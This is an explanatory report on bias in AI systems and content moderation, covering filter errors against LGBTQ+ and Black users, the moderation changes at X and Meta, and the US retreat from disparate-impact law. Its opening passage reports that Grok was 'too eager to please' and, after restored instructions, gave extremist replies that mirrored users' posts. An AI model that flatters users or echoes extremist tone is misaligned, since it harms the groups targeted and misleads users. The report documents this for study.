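Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation, blaming a different change. It said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reply like a human and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it could answer an extremist post with an extremist reply.

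xAI said that it identified these lines through experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions, and that the underlying model wasn't to blame. If so, this is unusually direct evidence that a few sentences can undo much of a chatbot's fairness training. It also suggests that the model could already produce this material and that its usual instructions had helped to prevent it.

But xAI didn't publish the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed. The instruction to match other people's tone may have mattered more than the permission to offend. So the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a company only deleted an instruction to treat groups fairly. xAI could reverse the change within a day because Grok's replies were public and the failure was obvious. A similar change to a tool that privately ranks job applicants might go unnoticed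 for months.

### Further training and compression

Companies can also weaken a correction by accident. Many train a finished model further on their own text, and the effect on bias depends on what that text contains. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), one round of training on slanted stories raised a Llama model's bias score against Muslims by 40 points, while training on neutral stories left it almost unchanged.

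Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely or deleting some of them. Studies have found mixed effects on bias, depending on the method and the amount of compression. Hooker and colleagues showed in 2020 that compressed image models could keep almost the same overall accuracy while making more mistakes on underrepresented groups. A company that retrains or compresses a model should therefore repeat the original developer's bias tests on the version it plans to use.

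## What do moderation filters, and their loosening, do to LGBTQ+ and Black users?

Social media companies use automated filters to find posts that may break their rules. A filter can miss abuse, or it can flag harmless posts because of how their authors write. Both errors matter to LGBTQ+ and Black users, who are often targets of abuse and sometimes use words among themselves that outsiders use as insults.

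A typical filter gives each post a score, and the company removes or reviews anything above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff leaves up more harmless posts but also more abuse, and lowering it does the opposite. A company can both flag fewer harmless posts and miss less abuse only with a filter that better distinguishes the two.

### Harmless posts that filters flagged

In 2019, Perspective, a scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

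In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such gaps. They trained one classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets, which crowdworkers had given labels such as harmless, offensive or hateful.

| Classifier's mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
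| First collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged too many tweets in one dialect and too few in the other. The 46.3% figure is probably too high as a measure of how many harmless tweets were flagged, because hate speech is a separate category in the first collection, so a hateful tweet that the classifier labels merely "offensive" also counts as a mistake. The researchers also had to infer each tweet's dialect from its words. But when they ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race, it was still about 1.5 times as likely to label Black authors' tweets offensive.

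Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) found a similar problem for LGBTQ+ users. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, they used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated many of the queens' accounts as more toxic than accounts run by white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which linguists think helps LGBTQ+ people cope with real hostility, but Perspective couldn't distinguish these insults from sincere ones.

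Members of a group may also reclaim a slur by using it for themselves. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group in question, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. Whether a post is abusive can therefore depend on the author's identity, which may not be in the text.

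Given only the text, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts by group members, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it flagged about four in five of the harmless posts. That rate would be lower for everyday posts, because the researchers picked tweets that another filter had given high toxicity scores.

Dorn and colleagues also report that the models did worst on posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group. This seems to be because scores on the measure they used get worse when harmful posts are rare. Only about 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, so even a fairly careful filter would have been wrong about most of the posts it flagged. GPT-3.5 seems to have flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this set, a smaller share than among the rest.

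### Labels without context

These filters learned from the judgements of annotators, who usually saw a tweet with no information about who wrote it or to whom. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share of African American English tweets they thought could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. The share was 30.1% when the instructions asked annotators to consider the author's likely race.

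Annotators' own views also affect how they label posts. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their answers to questions about race, free speech and politics. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to this group's ratings than to other people's. The same labels can therefore lead a filter to wrongly remove Black users' posts and leave up abuse aimed at them.

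A filter also learns which words tend to appear in abuse. If most posts containing "queer" in its training data are insults, the word itself raises the score, even in a sentence like "We fought hard for queer rights." More examples of harmless use would help, but some developers have removed such examples before training.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a collection of 365 million web pages used to train several language models. The collection's creators had deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

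Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were also more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Many of these deleted pages were pornographic or offensive, but in a small sample, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. Some of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage.

African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained in the collection. Without the word list, its share would have been only about 0.11%, so the list wasn't the main reason the share was so low.

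### Do current filters do better?

Newer filters are often language models that check posts against a written policy. They make fewer mistakes than older filters, but even the best still flag many harmless posts.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems on both errors. The harmless posts closely resembled hate speech and included reclaimed slurs, friendly swearing and replies that quoted hateful posts to condemn them. The hateful posts contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows the results for English.

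| System | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version (2025) | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large version (2025) | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard (2025) | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The large version of Qwen3Guard missed less hate and wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts than the small one, which changing the cutoff can't achieve. PolyGuard missed almost no hate but flagged more harmless posts than the word list did. The small Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 52% of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs. Four systems tested in 2021 wrongly flagged 60% to 82% of such posts, so there has been some progress.

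The real rates on a social network would be lower, since few everyday posts look this much like hate speech. The three newest systems were built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Better results in English don't guarantee better results in other languages. The large Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the hateful posts in Arabic. Two of the study's three researchers work for Tuteliq, which sells safety software.

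*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) focused on reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang gave eight systems, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool, 300 real posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or a sexist one, and compared the systems' answers with those of people from the groups those slurs target. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no system scored above 0.30 overall. For the n-word, nearly every score was below zero. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

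Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's tool did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the instructions. The comparison slightly disadvantages the filters, because the people judging the posts had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which isn't a safe assumption when filtering strangers' posts. The systems also date from 2024 or earlier, so today's strongest models may do better.

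*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial filters and found that they, too, relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Black". They often missed coded hate that avoided those words, especially hate against LGBTQ+ and disabled people. They also too often flagged reclaimed words, dialect and arguments against hate.

Which posts are removed also depends on whose moderation system a site uses. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted, and that these differences were larger for some groups than others, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. A Black user's post may therefore stay up on one site and be removed from another with similar rules.

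Older filters are still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the average toxicity score from toxic-bert, a widely used open model, was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English.

These studies all tested filters, and none counted what platforms removed. Dorn and colleagues cite research suggesting that platforms remove transgender people's posts disproportionately often, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this is due to automated filters.

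### Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Telling annotators about dialect reduces the number of harmless tweets labelled offensive, but Sap and colleagues didn't measure whether it also led annotators to excuse real abuse. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that mentioning race can strengthen an annotator's prejudices.

Developers can also change how they train a classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposes teaching it to recognise abuse while hiding signs of dialect from it. The survey describes another method that reduced bias against tweets in African American English on two datasets. That method adjusted the classifier's whole vocabulary, but researchers checked only for racial bias, so they could have missed it making the filter worse for other groups.

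Dorn and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They told three language models that the author belonged to the group and gave them four worked examples with explanations. The table shows approximate error rates calculated from the published results.

| Model | Harmless posts flagged, text only | Harmless posts flagged, with identity and examples | Harmful posts missed, text only | Harmful posts missed, with identity and examples |
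|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 3% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 | 71% | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 35% | 72% |

For GPT-3.5, this looks like a good trade-off. In 1,000 posts like these, 155 of them harmful, it would wrongly flag about 370 fewer posts and miss about 11 more harmful ones. Mistral would wrongly flag about 230 fewer but miss most of the harmful posts.

Knowing who wrote a post can also help a filter catch abuse. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 that an outsider had written the post but gave it no examples, it caught 80% of the harmful posts, up from 64%. But a platform rarely knows whether a user is gay, transgender or Black. Asking users would create a sensitive database, and people could lie to get away with slurs.

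A simpler correction is to write an exception into the policy. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to specify that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated chance of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and 6 points for derogatory ones. Because the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, the exception may have helped the model distinguish the two a little, though the researchers describe the shift as uniform and no help in telling them apart. The exception would also let more abuse through.

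Longer definitions improved the results of GPT-4o and three other systems but made those of Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The researchers could not change the policy in WildGuard or LlamaGuard 3, so a company that uses either one may discover the bias but be unable to correct it with an instruction.

### X after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. Most of the staff left, including many who worked on safety, and the company disbanded the outside council that advised it on moderation. In April 2023 it dropped a rule against deliberately calling transgender people by their former names or the wrong pronouns.

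In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They collected English posts containing words from a list of slurs during five random five-minute periods each day. They then used Perspective to discard posts with low toxicity scores or a lot of sexual content, which left about 3,000 posts. The table shows their weekly estimates for the whole platform.

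| Posts per week | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| With a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| With a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| With a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Ordinary posts, for comparison | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

Musk had said that people were seeing less hate speech, and X's stated policy was to permit more of it but show it to fewer people. Hickey and colleagues couldn't directly test whether people were seeing less, because they had no view counts from before Musk bought the platform, so they counted likes instead. Weekly likes on hate posts rose by 70%. Likes on ordinary posts rose by less, though the paper's figures for that increase range from 4% to 32%.

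The rise in transphobic slurs is the least precise of these results. The researchers sampled only 25 minutes of each day, so their estimate of 115 posts a week before the purchase is based on finding two a week. After the purchase, they found about seven a week. The increase is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Perspective also scores some posts containing reclaimed slurs as toxic, the problem that Dias Oliva and colleagues found. Hickey and colleagues read 100 of the posts that remained after filtering and judged 91 to be clearly harmful. Most of the other nine contained reclaimed words or pornography, or condemned a slur. This error is too small to explain the overall rise. It could matter more for transphobic slurs, because only about nine of the 100 posts would have contained one, and the misclassified posts were often by transgender sex workers.

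The method also misses abuse that contains no slur, such as insulting transgender users by using the wrong pronouns, even if such posts became more common after X dropped its rule. *Toxic Twitter*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that tweets linking LGBTQ+ people to "grooming" children rose by 119% after the purchase.

Neither count shows that looser moderation caused the increase. Hate speech on X began to rise shortly before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected him to relax the rules. A spike in April 2023 followed a controversy over a beer advert featuring a transgender woman, but even without the worst week, the overall rise was 44%. Hickey and colleagues had no information about X's internal decisions, and X cut off their data access during the study. They suggest that outside events started the rise and that X's policies may have sustained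 it.

### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its rules on hateful conduct and how it enforces them. To justify the changes, Meta said it had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. It also argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

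Meta's new rules let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill or abnormal, which the company justified by citing political and religious debate. Users could also argue that women shouldn't work in the military, policing or teaching, and Meta deleted a ban on describing women as household objects or property. The rules allowed insults and calls for exclusion in discussions of immigration, homosexuality and transgender rights. According to training materials The Intercept obtained, moderators were to leave up a post calling immigrants filthy.

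Meta also stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations and would act on them only after somebody reported a post. The systems would keep searching for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For many other rules, Meta raised the level of confidence required before the systems removed anything.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that moderation mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%.

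The fall in mistakes doesn't show that the filters became more accurate. Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, of which 150 were harmless. If it now removes 500, of which 75 are harmless, it makes half as many mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. It also leaves up 425 harmful posts that it would once have removed.

Meta's figures on hateful conduct are an even poorer guide, because they count only posts that break the current rules. A post calling gay people mentally ill broke the rules in December 2024 but was allowed a month later. If users wrote twice as many such posts, Meta's measure of violations wouldn't rise.

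The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess those effects and report on them every six months. But in the same set of rulings, a majority agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two videos criticising transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports.

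In June 2025, the advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of about 7,000 users in 86 countries, 77% of whom said they felt less safe expressing themselves on Meta's platforms. The respondents were not a random sample. They came from groups that Meta's moderation changes might affect and chose to answer a campaign's survey, and those who had seen abuse were probably more likely to take part. The survey is evidence that many people felt less safe, but it can't show how common the feeling is or how much abuse increased.

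It is unclear whether anyone outside Meta has made a before-and-after count like the one for X. Such a count would have to apply the same definition of abuse to both periods, regardless of Meta's rules at the time.

### Did looser enforcement restore silenced speech?

Black and LGBTQ+ users had complained about wrongful removals for years before Meta did, so they could in principle be among the main beneficiaries of looser moderation. If Meta halved its mistakes for every group, the groups with the most wrongful removals would regain the most posts. But Meta doesn't break its figure down by group or dialect, so the figure can't show whether this happened.

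Raising the score at which a filter removes posts may help LGBTQ+ and Black users less than others, because the posts that filters misread most badly have very high scores. Suppose a platform had used Perspective in 2019 and raised its cutoff from 70% to 85%. A borderline insult with a score of 80% would have stayed up, but "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%, would still have come down.

Relying on reports from users could help more, since a joke between friends may never offend anyone enough to report it. But it could also let hostile users choose whose posts Meta reviews. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2022, an Instagram account posted Arabic slurs for effeminate men to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, and removed it again after another user reported it.

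Meta's rules at the time allowed people to reclaim slurs, so the fault lay in enforcement. In 2025, Meta began permitting statements such as calling gay people mentally ill. Few of the newly permitted statements were ones that LGBTQ+ users had been trying to make about themselves, so the change did little to correct the mistakes that had silenced them.

While X relaxed its approach to hate speech in general, it began treating "cisgender", an ordinary term for people who aren't transgender, as a slur. Transgender users could therefore see more abuse on X and still risk having their own posts restricted. Hickey and colleagues didn't measure whether Black or LGBTQ+ users posted more or less after the purchase, or how many of these users' harmless posts X removed.

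## Which legal duties have been withdrawn since 2025, and what effects can be measured?

Since April 2025 the US government has been abandoning the theory of disparate impact, under which employers and lenders are liable for unjustified unequal effects whatever they intended. That liability has given companies their main legal reason to test models for gaps between groups. A law that forbids only intentional discrimination is hard to apply to a model, because a model has no intentions. Amazon's recruitment software, for example, marked down CVs containing the word "women's" although nobody had programmed it to, and a woman rejected because of it would have struggled to prove that anyone meant to exclude her.

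### The three-step test

The theory of disparate impact comes from Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a 1971 Supreme Court case. A power company required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test, and both requirements excluded more Black applicants than white ones. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, so the court ruled against the company without requiring proof of intent. In 1991 Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal job discrimination law.

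Suppose a screening tool recommends 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The rejected applicants must first show that the tool causes the gap. Showing that the company employs few people from group B isn't enough, because few may have applied.

The employer must then prove that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example by showing that people with higher scores do better work. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win if they identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap between the groups and the employer refuses to adopt it. For example, a version of the tool that ignores career breaks might predict performance just as well and recommend 48 people from group A and 40 from group B.

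A gap is therefore not unlawful by itself, but an employer that has never tested its tool will have trouble defending one. Testing beforehand usually costs less than losing a lawsuit.

### What the government has withdrawn

| Date | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority | The statutes, private lawsuits and state laws |
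| September 2025 | The EEOC, which enforces job discrimination law, starts closing complaints based only on disparate impact | Workers' right to sue |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money | The ban on intentional discrimination |
| January 2026 | The housing department proposes deleting its disparate impact regulation | The Fair Housing Act and a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
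| June 2026 | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls the EEOC's approach unconstitutional | Court precedents and age discrimination claims |
| July 2026 | A new credit rule rejects disparate impact | Mortgage claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws |
| December 2026 | The EEOC votes to rescind its selection guidelines and stop collecting workforce data by race and sex | Title VII |

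The withdrawals began with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies had 45 days to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact and 90 days to review existing court orders that did. The president also asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and this one doesn't stop private individuals from suing.

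### Jobs

In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff in an internal memo that by the end of the month they should close nearly all pending complaints based solely on unintentional discrimination. Workers would then get letters giving them 90 days to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025).

One such complaint came from a former Amazon delivery driver, who alleged that strict delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. She has sued the EEOC for dropping the complaint. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) covers her lawsuit and describes it as unlikely to change the agency's priorities.

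The right to sue is a weak substitute for an investigation. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a screening tool treated other applicants, and finding out requires lawyers, statisticians and the employer's records. Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that advises employers, notes that private lawyers have avoided large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying victims. Mobley v. Workday is an exception, but after almost four years the parties are still arguing about who may join the case.

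The EEOC has also removed its advice on AI, which included a 2023 document encouraging employers to check AI tools for unequal effects and a 2022 document explaining how to avoid discriminating against disabled people. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the agency has cut many of the statisticians and labour economists it needs to build discrimination cases. In October 2026, it withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

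The selection guidelines that the EEOC voted to rescind in December partly protected employers. They set out how to prove that a test is job-related, and courts had long accepted that method. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that rescinding the guidelines removes the accepted method of defence but leaves employers liable. An employer whose tool has a large gap between groups could be worse off than before. In July the agency was also planning to end a separate requirement to keep records of how selection procedures affect each race and sex. Without those records, neither employers nor the people suing them could easily prove their case.

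The federal government has also applied the change to its own hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel rules.

### Hospitals, housing and credit

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and many state benefits offices. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule that effectively ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. Other agencies have their own Title VI regulations, and the president has told the Attorney General to start repealing or amending those.

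Private lawsuits can't make up for this withdrawal because the Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate impact rules, which left enforcement to government agencies. If a hospital used a score that underestimated how ill its Black patients were, as the cost-based health score did, those patients would have no disparate impact claim under Title VI once the responsible agency stopped recognizing such claims, though state law might still help them.

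The change in housing is smaller. In January 2026, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation and leaving the subject to the courts, but the proposal was not yet final in mid-2026. Tenants and borrowers could still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. HUD says the proposal changes nobody's rights or obligations.

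The department has changed course before. It issued a disparate impact rule in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a court blocked, and restored the original in 2023. Landlords and lenders that plan several years ahead may therefore want to keep their testing.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For almost 50 years, the regulation under that act recognised an "effects test" for lending, which gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. The regulation's new text, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the act contains no effects test.

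The new rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using a proxy, such as picking ZIP codes in order to avoid Black borrowers. But if a lender's model learns by itself to reject the same borrowers, the lender probably doesn't break the rule unless someone can show that it meant this to happen. The law allows special credit programmes for people who have trouble getting loans, but the rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex as a condition for these programmes.

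The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, describes borrowers' remaining legal options in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers must rely on state law or persuade a court that the bureau has misread the act. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

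The National Fair Housing Alliance is asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the rule. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model, is one of the firms representing the alliance. Briefing is due to run until January 2027, and the alliance hasn't asked the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

### The order on "woke AI"

The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" applies to government purchasing and doesn't regulate how companies treat applicants. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers shouldn't build into a model's answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts.

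The order doesn't ban bias testing, and private employers and lenders can still use any model they like. It could affect them indirectly, because developers often sell the same model to the government and to private customers. A developer might weaken the model's fairness training to keep federal contracts, but it is unclear whether any has.

### A narrower version of the test

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would keep disparate-impact claims and their three-step test but make each step much harder for the people suing. In the Office's view, the law may use unequal effects only to expose practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory.

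In the screening example, the applicants would have to identify the specific practice that caused the gap when they filed their case, before seeing the company's records. This is difficult with software that combines hundreds of inputs. But Title VII lets people challenge a whole process if its parts can't be separated, which might help the applicants.

The opinion would make the employer's defence easy. Under it, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones would be unlawful. An employer might need only a plausible claim that its tool finds good workers, rather than a study showing that it does.

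The alternative would have to be equally effective in every respect, including cost. If its cost or effectiveness were open to reasonable debate, the employer would win. A model that recommended many more people from group B but was half a percentage point less accurate would probably fail this test.

This version could even discourage testing. The Office of Legal Counsel would infer that an employer likely intended to discriminate if it refused an alternative that has no disadvantages. A company could avoid creating such evidence by never looking for alternative models.

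But the opinion doesn't bind courts hearing private or state cases, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) explains. It also doesn't affect disparate impact claims about age, including those against Workday, and it allows statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion doesn't mark the end of disparate impact. The opinion may have a larger effect later if it helps persuade the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

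### Does liability for effects push companies to use race?

The government argues that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Almost any hiring requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions until groups are selected at similar rates. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is the promotion exam that New Haven discarded because of the race of the firefighters who passed.

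According to the opinion, even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, searching for a less discriminatory model, which is a form of debiasing, would also be suspect.

One reply is that the government exaggerates what the law demands. The executive order describes a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ in certain circumstances. In the screening example, however, the employer can keep its tool despite the gap if the tool predicts good work and nobody can find an equally good one with a smaller gap. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the president of misunderstanding the law.

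An employer can also fix a tool without treating anyone differently by race. If career breaks don't predict performance, ignoring them gives every applicant a more accurate score. The case for ignoring them doesn't depend on race, even if a test for racial gaps revealed the problem. This argument is weaker when the fairer model is less accurate, because the employer then gives up accuracy purely to narrow the gap.

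The opinion's position is hard to apply consistently. It treats refusing an equally good model with a smaller gap as a sign of discrimination, but also treats adopting a model to change the racial balance as discrimination. An employer could avoid the contradiction by choosing the model with the smaller gap for another reason, such as lower cost, but two equally good models may not provide such a reason.

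The opinion relies on court cases and legal scholarship rather than data on how often employers use race to avoid lawsuits. The New Haven case shows that this can happen, but also that existing law can stop it, since the city lost.

Disparate impact law can also protect white people and men, as the Office of Legal Counsel insists. If a screening tool unintentionally favoured Black names or women, as many newer language models did in the CV experiments, a white man could use the theory to challenge it. But a federal agency that has stopped pursuing disparate impact cases would not pursue his.

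Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's retreat because employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that several former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

### States and the European Union

Some states have instead added or reaffirmed protections. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules under its own discrimination law. The rules cover areas including jobs, housing and lending, and expressly apply to automated decision tools. A company that uses one hiring tool nationwide, including in New Jersey, therefore still has a reason to test it. NCLC reports that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in 2026, and that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that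 disparate impact can still be illegal in that state. New York City's audit law also remains in force.

State duties can be unreliable too. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. The law therefore imposed no duties during the first year of the federal withdrawal, when companies were deciding whether to keep testing for bias.

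European privacy law restricts the use of data on race, health and sexual orientation, which may prevent developers from checking whether an AI system treats people differently based on these traits. The European Union's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, process this data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

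The act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules and extending the permission to other AI systems. The permission allows developers to test their systems, but it doesn't guarantee that they will correct the problems they find.

### Has anything measurable changed?

No known study isolates the effect of any of these withdrawals on people subject to algorithmic decisions. The available evidence is weak and concerns how companies behave.

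Labour economists told Bloomberg Government in June 2026 that fewer new clients had asked in recent years for broad bias audits, which cover pay, promotion and background checks as well as hiring. These economists sell this kind of analysis, so they would notice a fall in demand, but the evidence is only a few people's impressions, and the period they described may have begun before the executive order. An adviser to employers had seen no major shift. Another economist reported more interest in checking how practices affect white men, so companies may be changing what they test for as well as how much they test.

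Complaint counts can't show whether discrimination has risen or fallen. The EEOC closed its disparate impact cases as a matter of policy, so a fall in their number would show only that staff followed that policy. If fewer workers complain in future, it may be because they face less discrimination or because they think complaining is pointless.

Lending data is most limited where the credit rule matters most, in credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because lenders generally aren't allowed to ask those applicants their race. Mortgage lenders do report applicants' race to the government, but the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the figures for 2026 will not be available until 2027.

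An effect could be too small to see in national figures at first. Suppose one employer in ten stops testing its screening tool, and at those employers the share of group B applicants invited to interview falls from 20% to 18%. If all employers have the same number of group B applicants, the overall share falls by 0.2 percentage points. A recession or a new version of a popular hiring tool could easily hide a change that small. Employers may also keep testing for now, since the next administration could reverse the policy and private lawsuits remain possible.

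### When federal contractors left affirmative action

The closest precedent with measured outcomes comes from hiring by people. Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to take affirmative action from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Larger contractors also had to write plans for recruiting minorities and women. Companies became subject to these rules when they won a federal contract and could leave them when they stopped being contractors.

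*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) estimated the effect of affirmative action rules by comparing changes in workplaces' staff from 1978 to 2004, as the workplaces came under the rules and left them at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or eight people in a workforce of 1,000. The Black share kept growing at a similar pace after workplaces stopped being subject to the rules.

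Miller's explanation is that the rules led employers to improve how they screened applicants. Once a company has paid for a better way to identify good candidates, it has little reason to abandon it. If bias testing works the same way, companies that already do it may continue without a legal duty, and the main loss would be the testing that other companies would have started under that duty.

But Miller studied companies that left the affirmative action rules one at a time. Those companies were still subject to Title VII, including its disparate impact provisions, and some may have expected to win another federal contract. The current withdrawal affects the whole country at once and weakens the Title VII enforcement that those companies still faced. Affirmative action also required employers to recruit actively, which is more than disparate impact law requires.

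Fairer hiring practices may not last as long in software as in a personnel department. A manager who has learned to judge applicants better can keep doing so for years, but a company may replace its screening model several times a year, and each new version can bring a bias back if nobody tests it. But a correction that a vendor builds into its product could remain after an employer loses interest in fairness.

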